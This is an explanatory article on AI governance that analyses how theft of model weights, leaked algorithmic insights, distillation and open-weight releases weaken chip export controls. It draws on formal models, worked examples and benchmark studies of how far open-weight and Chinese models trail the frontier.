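# Model weight security and the weakening of chip controls in AI governance

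## Chips, weights and know-how: what is being protected

Model weight security is the practice of keeping unauthorized people from obtaining a trained AI model's weights, the large file of numbers at its core. It is part of computer security, but it also became a subject of AI governance because governments first tried to control advanced AI through the chips used to train it, and chip controls do not prevent someone from copying a file. A rival who copies the weights can skip training, the step that needed most of the chips, and a rival who learns the methods used to build the model can get by with fewer chips.

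### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Developers build it from data, algorithms and compute. The data are mostly text, amounting to trillions of words. Some of it is scraped from the internet, and some is written or graded by people specifically for training. The algorithms specify what the computer does with the data. Compute is the processing power that specialised chips supply for training and running models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) counts skilled people as a further input, because they make the other inputs work together.

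A developer starts with an architecture, the arrangement of mathematical operations that turns a user's text into an output. Before training, this output is close to meaningless. During training, the developer feeds in data, typically so that the model learns to predict the next piece of a text. An optimisation algorithm scores each prediction and slightly adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine how much each operation counts. After a vast number of adjustments, the model predicts well. The developer then refines it in post-training on worked solutions and on hard problems, with a numerical reward for solving them.

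Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, and each run takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. It compares these with an estimated inference cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

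A training run leaves the developer with a file of model weights. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, says that for today's leading models this file is probably several terabytes, small enough to fit on an ordinary hard drive. (Toner leads a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, and used to sit on OpenAI's board.) The developer also has the know-how used to produce the weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND study, call this know-how algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and design knowledge that let developers get more capability from the same compute. These insights can concern architecture, data preparation, post-training, or ways to run a finished model more cheaply.

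Insights vary widely in size. A complete training pipeline can take tens of thousands of lines of code, while a tuning trick may need only a sentence or two. Size is a poor guide to value, which makes valuable insights harder to protect. The central idea of the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, is short enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

A thief who steals a model's weights has a working model at once. One who steals an insight must still train a model, which takes chips, data and engineers, but can apply the insight to every model they train from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of improving a model by training it on people's ratings of its answers. A rival who had stolen the method before its publication would have had no new model to run that day,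 but would have gained an advantage that compounded with each later generation of models.

### Why governance began with chips

Of these inputs, the United States chose to control the chips. An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to send an item or technology to certain foreign countries or persons. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers these controls, issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which took effect in stages from 7 October 2022. It covered advanced computing chips going to China, computers containing them, items for Chinese supercomputers and certain chipmaking equipment. Most licence applications for the chips faced a presumption of denial. The bureau cited mostly military uses, such as battlefield decision-making and nuclear weapons design, but also AI-assisted surveillance of citizens.

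Sastry and colleagues set out the general case for starting there sixteen months later, and it rests on four properties of the hardware.

Chips are detectable because frontier training takes tens of thousands of them in large data centres. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading chip of the time, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. A data centre of that size needs permits and a power supply, and it usually shows on satellite images. Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever possesses one can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. While one customer is computing on a chip, nobody else can use the same capacity. Chips are also countable, and their speed and memory are measurable.

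The last property of AI chips is that very few firms can make them. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors. Each of these stages of the supply chain is a chokepoint, meaning that so few firms or states control it that they can deny it to others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares the strategic position of AI chips to that of uranium in the nuclear age.

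Chips are a little harder to control than this comparison suggests. Satellite images can show a data centre but not what runs inside it, and a Chinese company that could not legally buy a top Nvidia processor could still rent time on one, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia* (2026) explains. The Commerce Department moved against that practice only in November 2026, four years after the first chip controls. According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), its new rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries.

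### What copying changes

Stolen model weights can be copied without limit at almost no cost, whereas a smuggled chip remains one chip. Deleting the original file does not remove the copies, and the owner cannot recall them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule that first put the weights of some advanced models under export control alongside chips, gives as one reason that stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously". RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

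A thief who has the weights needs little else. RAND lists two other requirements, the compute for inference and the model's architecture, and the architecture may be possible to work out from the structure of the weights. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy of a frontier model might run on a few dozen chips, compared with the tens of thousands used to train it. A policy that denies a rival enough chips to train a frontier model may therefore still leave it with easy access to enough chips to run a stolen one.

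Weights have some properties that help a defender. Sastry and colleagues rate trained models low for detectability and quantifiability, but medium for excludability and high for concentration, because only a handful of organisations produce the best ones. Several terabytes leaving a network should attract attention. Most people who use a model need only its answers, so a developer can keep the file behind an interface that makes copying hard. RAND focused on weights partly for this reason, and it grades defences on five security levels according to the attacks they are meant to stop, from those by amateurs to top-priority operations by the most capable states.

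Know-how is harder to protect because it is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and people can pass it on in a conversation. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

### The argument in premises

Hendrycks and colleagues list the security of chips and the security of weights side by side as means of keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states. The reasoning that joins the two applies to rival powers as well. In numbered form:

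1. Training a frontier model takes a large quantity of scarce chips, which a government can withhold from a rival.
2. Training produces a file that anyone can copy, by methods that are ideas and can travel with a person.
3. A rival with the file needs only enough chips to run it, and a rival with the ideas needs fewer chips to train a comparable model.
4. Withholding chips therefore withholds the frontier only while the file and the ideas stay in.
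5. As chips constrain rivals less, more of the remaining lead rests on secrecy.

The claim that chip controls depend on secrecy follows from the statements above it, and nobody disputes that files are easy to copy. Most of the other claims are empirical. The number of chips a frontier model requires, how well a government can keep them from a rival, and the rate at which files and ideas leak all change from year to year.

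A leak weakens chip controls but does not make them worthless, and the size of the loss depends on what the thief wants the model for. A few dozen chips can run one copy of a stolen model, but serving a population or running large numbers of software agents takes far more. Most of the world's AI compute already goes to inference rather than training. A state short of chips could therefore steal the best model in existence and still be unable to use it at scale. A stolen training method is likewise of little direct use to someone without the chips to train a model.

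The claim that a growing share of the lead depends on secrecy is the least well supported of the five. Part of that claim is that chips constrain rivals less over time. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, explains how this could happen. Once somebody has demonstrated a capability, better hardware, more efficient algorithms and the spread of knowledge make it cheaper for others to reproduce, so export controls delay rivals only for a limited time. But this is a stylised economic model of reaching a fixed level of capability. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, but they also estimate that the compute used in frontier training grows roughly fivefold a year. Chips can therefore still protect the newest capabilities after they stop protecting older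 ones.

Whatever lead remains may consist partly of money, talent or a head start, not only of secrets. A secret is worth guarding only until somebody else works it out, which takes years for some techniques and weeks for others. Toner warned the Senate against assuming that Chinese progress rests solely on theft, since Chinese scientists and engineers are "genuinely innovative". If a rival would soon have found the same method unaided, perfect security at the developer would have delayed that rival by only a few months.

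### Four ways out

A model's capabilities can leave the company that built it through theft of the weights, leaked insights, distillation from the model's outputs, or deliberate release, and the defences against these have little in common.

Theft of model weights is exfiltration in the strict sense, which means copying protected data out of the systems meant to hold it. The thief, who may be a hacker or an employee, gets the complete model without needing the research team or the months of work that produced it. The thief can also alter the model and use it without the developer's monitoring. The theft does not include later models, so the stolen copy loses value as the developer builds newer ones.

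Insights leak less noticeably, and often legally. Toner observes that they frequently move between companies and countries when researchers change jobs. Other insights are visible to outsiders once a product is released. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Outsiders could notice the concept and reverse-engineer it, and securing the developer's servers would not have prevented this.

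Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the other's abilities. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can also use it to copy some of a model's abilities without permission, through accounts that look like those of ordinary customers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington think tank on security policy, stresses that the technique bypasses all the protections a company has paid for to guard its weights, because it never touches them. The developer cannot prevent this completely without ceasing to sell access to the model.

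How much a competitor gains from distillation is unsettled. Toner judges that it cannot steal a model wholesale. She thinks it supplies training data and lets a developer shorten or skip some stages, but is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese companies follow so closely. CNAS considers the threat strategic but concedes that measuring the gain directly would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic, which sells the models in question and supports export controls, argues in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that distillation undermines those controls, but also that large-scale extraction itself requires advanced chips. If so, a rival with little hardware would be less able to use distillation to get around the controls.

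Developers who deliberately release open-weight models let anyone download the weights, so no breach is involved. RAND notes that securing particular copies is pointless after publication. Chip controls can then limit only how widely a rival runs or modifies the model. A company that has distilled abilities from a closed model, whose weights are not public, may also publish the weights of its own model. Those abilities then become available to people who never had an account with the original developer.

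## Formal models: what a leak is worth to someone short of chips

A leak undoes chip controls only if it gives a rival something the rival could not have produced in time with its own chips. Estimating how much a leak gives the rival requires a model of what the rival could do without it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) built a simple one in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*.

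### What a rival can do unaided

The model turns money into performance in two steps. Hardware price-performance, f_h, determines how many operations b an investment of i dollars buys, so b = f_h(i). Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, determines how well a model trained with those operations performs, so p = f_a(b). Put together:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as a language model's error on text it was not trained on. Both functions rise over time because chips get cheaper and algorithms get better.

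The cost of reaching any given level of AI performance falls each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance that a fixed budget buys also rises each year, which they call the performance effect. The access effect lets poorer developers reach what used to be the frontier, while the performance effect lets the richest developers push the frontier further. As long as more money buys more performance, the biggest spender always has the best model, however fast efficiency improves.

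These equations do not include chip controls, but f_h can represent their effect. A rival that has to smuggle chips or use worse ones gets fewer operations per dollar. This lowers its f_h and puts it in the same position as a developer with a smaller budget.

The leader's lasting advantage depends on simplifying assumptions that Pilz and colleagues state and later relax. They assume that each developer's spending stays constant, that everyone gets each efficiency improvement at the same time, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. They then note that developers can get around the last restriction through paid access to someone else's model, publicly released weights, or industrial espionage, which they cover in two sentences without an equation.

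The basic model assumes that every developer has every method, and the biggest spender still leads. A leak of methods can therefore only remove the extra lead that a developer gains by keeping methods private, which Pilz and colleagues add as a refinement. Stolen weights overturn the result that the biggest spender leads, because the thief's performance becomes the better of what it can train and what it has taken, and the stolen model's performance does not depend on the thief's own budget, chips or algorithms.

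### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, though the growth rates are close to those that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. Suppose the leader has ten times the rival's compute, and better algorithms make the same chips three times as productive each year. Suppose also that chip controls work so well that the rival's stock of chips does not grow at all. It is convenient to count in effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The rival needs ten times its present effective compute to match today's frontier, and it gains a factor of three a year:

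T = log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

Stolen weights cut this to zero. But the leader's compute also grows fivefold a year, so with the threefold gain from algorithms, its effective compute grows 15-fold a year. In the table, 1 is the effective compute of the best model the rival could train on the day of the theft.

| Years after the theft | Leader's newest model | Rival's own best model | Stolen copy | Copy compared with rival's own |
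|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 times |
| 1 | 150 | 3 | 10 | 3.3 times |
| 2 | 2,250 | 9 | 10 | 1.1 times |

After a year the copy is 15-fold behind the leader but still well ahead of anything the rival could have trained itself. After 2.1 years the rival could train an equally good model, so the theft no longer gives it an advantage. The rival could keep training the copy, but with so few chips this would add little compared with the leader's progress.

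*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of a race between a leader and a follower, measures the follower's lag as the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. By that measure, the rival in the example starts only ten months behind, because a leader growing 15-fold a year covers a tenfold gap in log 10 / log 15 ≈ 0.85 years. The rival needs 25 months to cover the same gap. A developer short of chips can therefore face a long wait even when its lag is short, and stealing the weights would let it skip that wait.

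Tighter chip controls lengthen that wait, so they increase the time a thief saves by stealing the weights. The wait in years is T = log G / log(a × k), where G is the gap, a is the yearly gain from algorithms and k is the yearly growth factor of the rival's own compute. With no growth in compute (k = 1), the wait is 2.1 years. It falls to 1.3 years if the rival doubles its compute every year, and to about ten months if the rival matches the leader's fivefold yearly growth.

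This supports the claim that chip controls depend on secrecy, but complicates the further claim that secrecy matters more as chips constrain rivals less. Looser chip constraints may well mean that a larger share of the lead over rivals rests on private methods, but they also shrink that lead, and stolen weights are worth less to a rival who could soon train an equivalent model.

### Stolen methods

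Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call stolen weights a deployable capability and a stolen insight a generative advantage, and they think some insights are worth more than any single model. An insight can also take up far less data. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about the race to advanced AI, treats the theft of one kilobyte of a developer's most important recent secrets as a serious loss, and puts the weights at two terabytes.

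Suppose, in the worked example, that the leader has kept a year's worth of methods secret. The gap in effective compute is then 30-fold rather than tenfold, and the rival needs 3.1 years to reach today's frontier. Stealing the methods brings the wait back to 2.1 years. For training, the theft is equivalent to tripling the rival's chips once. It provides no further tripling the next year, when the leader will have new secrets.

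A tripling is a lot compared with what chip controls are thought to achieve. In "Lock Down the Labs", part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner guessed that the controls on Nvidia chips made compute about three times as expensive for Chinese developers. If so, a single year of leaked methods would cancel out the controls. He expected leaks to become more damaging, because American developers had stopped publishing and might get years ahead, which would make their secrets worth ten or even a hundred times more compute to China. This is probably the boldest argument that secrecy matters more than chips.

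The weak point is the multiplication. Aschenbrenner's comparison treats an algorithmic gain as a fixed multiplier that works equally well on a large stock of chips and a small one. In symbols, capability C is the product of algorithms A and training compute T, or C = A × T. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets an extreme alternative beside it:

C = min(A, T) × T

In this version, better algorithms help only a developer with enough compute to exploit them. Suppose the rival has T = 1 and public methods worth A = 1, while the leader has 10 of each. Stealing the leader's methods raises the rival from 1 to 10 under the first formula but leaves it at 1 under the second, which takes the smaller of T and A.

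Reality seems to lie somewhere between the two. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models of two designs, the LSTM and the transformer that replaced it, and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same accuracy. The LSTM needed about eight times as much as the transformer at an easy target and 29 times as much at a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they could account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain since 2012. Two changes whose benefits grow with scale made up 88% of that gain, measured in logarithms. For someone training on a tiny budget, they estimate that the whole decade's progress may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold.

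This finding has limits. The largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers a roughly million-fold range of compute. The study also leaves out newer methods such as reinforcement learning for reasoning. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the statistical study behind the estimate that compute requirements halve every eight months, however, tested for gains that grow with scale and found them negligible. A state with a tenth of the leader's compute would also forgo much less of the benefit than a hobbyist with a millionth of it. Still, if Gundlach and colleagues are even partly right, "a year of secrets equals three times the chips" overstates what a thief short of chips would gain from an average year's methods.

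Some methods would be very useful to such a thief, though. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need to reach a given capability. It concludes that private know-how matters less for sustaining a lead at the frontier than for fitting existing capabilities into smaller, cheaper models. A rival short of chips would want those techniques most. It might also invent its own, since a developer with a fixed stock of chips has a strong reason to look for methods that work at small scale.

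Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief without the means to use a stolen method could still sell it to someone who has them, or use it to fill one particular gap. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

### Chips after the theft

Using a stolen model widely still takes chips, and Sastry and colleagues estimate that a model in high demand needs thousands of them. Suppose, again only for illustration, that one copy runs on 30 chips. A thief with 3,000 chips can then run 100 copies, while a developer with 30,000 can run 1,000 copies of the same model.

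The side with more chips can also get better answers from the same weights by letting the model work longer on each problem. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that using ten times as much compute on a task improves results roughly as much as training the model with five times as much compute (about 0.7 orders of magnitude). This works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming, and many techniques stop helping beyond some point.

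Ord goes further and considers a future in which training compute stalls at about the level of GPT-4 while inference per task grows a hundredfold. Stealing a model would then save the thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, a cost that falls about fourfold a year, and running it would still cost the thief much more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that training compute grows fivefold a year, which does not fit this scenario. But the point about running costs does not depend on the scenario, because the more a model's ability comes from long computation at the time of use, the less of that ability is in the file.

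Chip controls and secrecy are partly complements, each worth more when the other is in place, and partly substitutes, each able to stand in for the other. They are complements for training, because tight chip controls create a long wait that is worth protecting only if nobody can skip it by copying the weights. They are partial substitutes for use, because a shortage of chips limits the damage after secrecy has failed. A shortage also limits the damage from stolen methods, which yield less to a thief with less compute and, under the min formula, may yield nothing.

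One proposal would combine chip controls and weight security in the hardware. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe chips with a built-in processor that enforces rules about their use. Such chips could refuse to send a model's weights to any device outside an approved group, so controlling the chips would also help control who gets the weights. No existing system meets the necessary standard, and Aarne and Petrie warn that one compromised device might be enough to extract a model.

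### What the thief could have downloaded

So far, the rival in the example can either train a model or steal one, but it could also download the best open-weight model. The value of a theft is then the gap between the stolen model and the better of the two legal alternatives.

Open-weight models can greatly reduce the value of a theft. Suppose the best one trails the frontier by six months. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) says the delay is often less than a year. If the six-month lag holds, in six months anyone can have a model as good as today's best without stealing it, so the theft saves the rival six months instead of 2.1 years. A leader whose effective compute grows 15-fold a year gains a factor of about 3.9 in six months. The stolen model is therefore about 3.9 times ahead of the free one in effective compute, compared with ten times ahead of what the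 rival could train. With a lag of three months, the factor is about two.

The free model also evens out what a theft is worth to different thieves, because it gives them all the same starting point. Without it, a theft would be worth most to whoever is furthest behind, since a small state or a criminal group might need a decade to train such a model.

Dean predicted that American companies would make security less of a priority through 2025, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had brought open-weight models close to the leading American ones. That may be reasonable from a single company's point of view, since a thief gains little by stealing a model only slightly better than one that can be downloaded for free.

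Several things weaken this limit, though. The free model should be compared with the best model on the developer's servers, which may be ahead of anything the developer sells. The limit also lasts only as long as some company close to the frontier keeps releasing its weights, and these companies can stop. If part of their progress comes from distillation or leaked methods, better secrecy at the leading developers would widen the gap and make theft more valuable. A free model that is only slightly behind in general ability may also lack a dangerous ability that the stolen model has.

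### What the thief wants it for

That last possibility raises a more basic problem. The example measures everything in effective compute, but whether a 15-fold deficit matters depends on the task.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argued in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that returns to compute diminish, so a developer with a small fixed budget ("meek") should eventually come close to the performance of one whose spending grows exponentially, provided that both benefit from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. If so, a leak would eventually matter very little, because the lead that chip controls and secrecy protect would disappear anyway.

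Fogelson and colleagues, a group that includes all three of those researchers, have since narrowed the claim. They compare two developers whose effective compute grows by factors of a and b a year, with b larger than a. A measure of performance P is "meek" if the difference between them eventually vanishes:

P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t grows

Here C₀ is the compute both developers start with and t is time. Every measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers eventually approach that limit. A measure without an upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute (given a mild condition on the shape of the curve). For example, the success rate on one-hour programming tasks is meek because it can't exceed 100%, but the length of task a model can complete half the time has no upper limit, and the bigger spender stays ahead on it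 permanently. Both measures can describe the same models, so a government has to decide which one it cares about before it can say whether a rival is catching up.

They therefore conclude that chip controls cause a delay for abilities with a ceiling and can sustain a lasting gap for abilities without one. This result requires some algorithmic progress to reach everyone, but it need not be much. Secrecy that slows the spread of methods postpones convergence but doesn't prevent it unless sharing stops altogether. The mathematics does not determine how long convergence takes, and the gap usually widens before it closes.

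How long stolen weights stay competitive also depends on whether there is a ceiling. Without one, a stolen copy keeps falling further behind, and a thief who wants to compete has to keep stealing. If the copy is already close to a ceiling, the leader's later progress barely reduces the copy's value to the thief.

Some of the most feared uses are of the second kind. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a model that can reliably guide a novice through key steps towards a chemical or biological weapon. Most of the harm becomes possible once a model passes that threshold, however far the frontier has moved since. A group with this aim needs only one theft and a few dozen chips, and no plausible chip control would stop it from using the stolen model. The argument that leaks undo chip controls is nearly conclusive here, as long as no open-weight model has already passed the threshold. Some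 dangerous abilities are exceptions. In cyberattacks, for example, the number of targets and the speed of attack depend on how many copies of the model the attacker can run.

The argument is much weaker for a state that wants to match a rival's whole economy or army of AI agents. One stolen file gives such a state only a temporary boost, and its shortage of chips still limits it. It would gain more from a steady supply of methods, if it could use them.

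Stolen weights would be worth more if the model could do AI research. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner conceded that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe would have done little for China, and was more worried about the theft of a model that could automate the work of AI researchers. The thief could use copies of that model to invent new methods, and so keep improving on what it had stolen as the leader advanced. But running those copies would also take chips. Aarne and Petrie point out that if AI systems speed up algorithmic progress, a state with more compute can put more of them to work on it. A thief with a tenth of the leader's chips could run about a tenth as many automated researchers, and would have less compute for testing their ideas.

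## Measurements of how far chips still hold rivals back

Researchers can use published models to estimate how fast algorithms are improving, and benchmark scores to estimate how far a rival is behind the frontier. Both help determine how long the rival must wait, but so does its number of chips, which few researchers can see.

### How fast the same ability gets cheaper

The estimate that compute requirements halve every eight months comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho and colleagues. They fitted equations to more than 200 test results on two standard bodies of text to separate the benefits of larger training runs from those of better methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues convert the result to a roughly threefold efficiency gain a year.

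The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. A rival with a fixed stock of chips and a tenfold compute deficit needs about 3.3 halvings to reach today's frontier, so chip controls could delay it by anywhere from 17 to 47 months. The data also end before reasoning models appeared. Over the period the data cover, Ho and colleagues found that larger training runs contributed more to progress than better methods did.

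Later studies mostly track prices, meaning what a customer pays to run a model that reaches a given score. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, used benchmark data from the research group Epoch AI and found that prices were falling five- to tenfold a year. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware and competition, so to isolate algorithmic progress the study looked only at open-weight models, where rival hosts compete on price, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left a gain of about threefold a year for inference, close to Ho and colleagues' figure for training.

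Estimates of the price trend vary widely with the test. *The Price of Progress* cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell about 25-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only threefold on another.

In the most recent estimate, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Roodman and Bye found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell 13-fold a year. For example, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents a question within 18 months. The cost falls fastest when an ability is new, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors arrive.

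The threefold figure is more relevant to chip controls. A price cut by an American company does not help a Chinese company train its own model, unless the cut comes from methods or hardware that the Chinese company can also get. The 13-fold figure matters more to someone who has already downloaded or stolen the weights, because some of the same savings reduce the number of chips needed to run the model.

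### DeepSeek and the $5.6 million run

DeepSeek brought these trends to public attention. It released the open-weight model V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, the following month. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, on several benchmarks. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, and many commentators concluded that a company could now train a frontier model for $5.6 million.

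That number comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3. The company multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek states in the report that the sum covers only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out the cost of owning the chips. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times as much. This outside estimate could be well off. But a company that wanted to repeat DeepSeek's work would have to pay for the experiments as well as the final run, so it would need a budget much closer to the larger figure.

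Even V3's $5.6 million was less surprising than it looked, because the cost of reaching a given level of performance was already falling. OpenAI had released GPT-4, which reportedly cost $78 million to train, 21 months before V3. If training efficiency tripled each year, matching GPT-4 should have cost about $11 million by the end of 2024, and less with cheaper hardware. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek was ahead of the trend, but by less than a factor of ten. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training at 4 × 10²⁴ operations and gives a speculative guess of ten times as many for o1.

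Critics of export controls argued that a shortage of chips had pushed DeepSeek to find efficiencies that richer companies had overlooked. Epoch AI agrees that a shortage encourages risky experiments with methods that save compute, but points out that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of chips. Defenders of the controls replied that DeepSeek had trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip that was designed to comply with the 2022 rules and whose sale to China the US banned only in October 2023. DeepSeek's success is therefore weak evidence of how a company would fare under controls without that gap. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

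### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models trail publicly available closed models. For each open-weight model, Raschka took its score on an index that combines many benchmarks and found the date when a closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

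Amazon can buy as many advanced chips as it can afford, but its open model still trails Moonshot's by about three months. Access to chips is evidently not enough to put a developer near the frontier, although Amazon may have given this model less priority.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag then grew by 29 days without any change to the model. Counting closed developers' private models might also lengthen the lag.

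Over a longer period, the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones has been fairly steady. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The gap between countries is larger. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14, and that every model at the frontier in that time was American.

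Other methods give conflicting results even on whether the gap has grown or shrunk. *How far behind are open models?* combined 17 benchmarks and found the gap smallest around the release of R1. *How far behind is open-source AI?* used a different index and found the gap widest, at nearly ten months, around the release of V3 a few weeks before R1, and much narrower since. In the 17-benchmark study, open models trailed by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. One likely reason is that developers of open models tune them, deliberately or not, to the public tests. If so, the lag of about three months on popular benchmarks understates the real gap.

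The lag is also longer on cyberattacks, one of the abilities that most worry governments. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the best open-weight model of October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind closed models. The British government's AI Security Institute tested that model's predecessor, GLM-5.2, in the summer. Its report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts the lag at four months on short tasks and just under seven on long simulated attacks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

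### The joint test of Kimi K3

A lag in months does not show how much worse the weaker model is. In July 2026, the British institute and its American counterpart made a more direct comparison by testing Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, just before Moonshot released its weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The other test simulates a company network and has the model attempt a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

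| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading American closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

The 76% average comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did beat GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model, which scored 24% and reached step 11 on average.

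The results have several limits. The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate path for the attacker. The institutes could run only some of their usual tests on Kimi K3, so its overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone and is uncertain. They also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) objects that customers don't use the models in that form. But this is the right comparison for weight security, because a thief can run a stolen model without those safeguards. The difference between 32% and 76% is therefore a fair indication of how much more an attacker could have gained by stealing the best American model that July than by waiting a few days to download Kimi K3.

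A model can trail well behind the leading ones and still be dangerous. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. An attacker would not need to steal a model and could rent the computing power for that sum.

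### The chips rivals have, and the chips they may buy

The United States has relaxed its controls on chip sales to China since 2025. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind Nvidia's best. The conditions include testing in the United States and a limit on volume relative to American sales. Faster chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation, remained under the presumption of denial. The November 2026 rule on third-party data centres tightened controls on renting chips abroad.

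The United States still has far more computing power than China. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

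American developers are also increasing their compute purchases at a rate few others can match. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. This suggests that the companies closest to the technology do not expect clever methods to replace chips. However, much of the money pays for serving customers, so the spending is weaker evidence about training than it looks. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of training frontier models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year.

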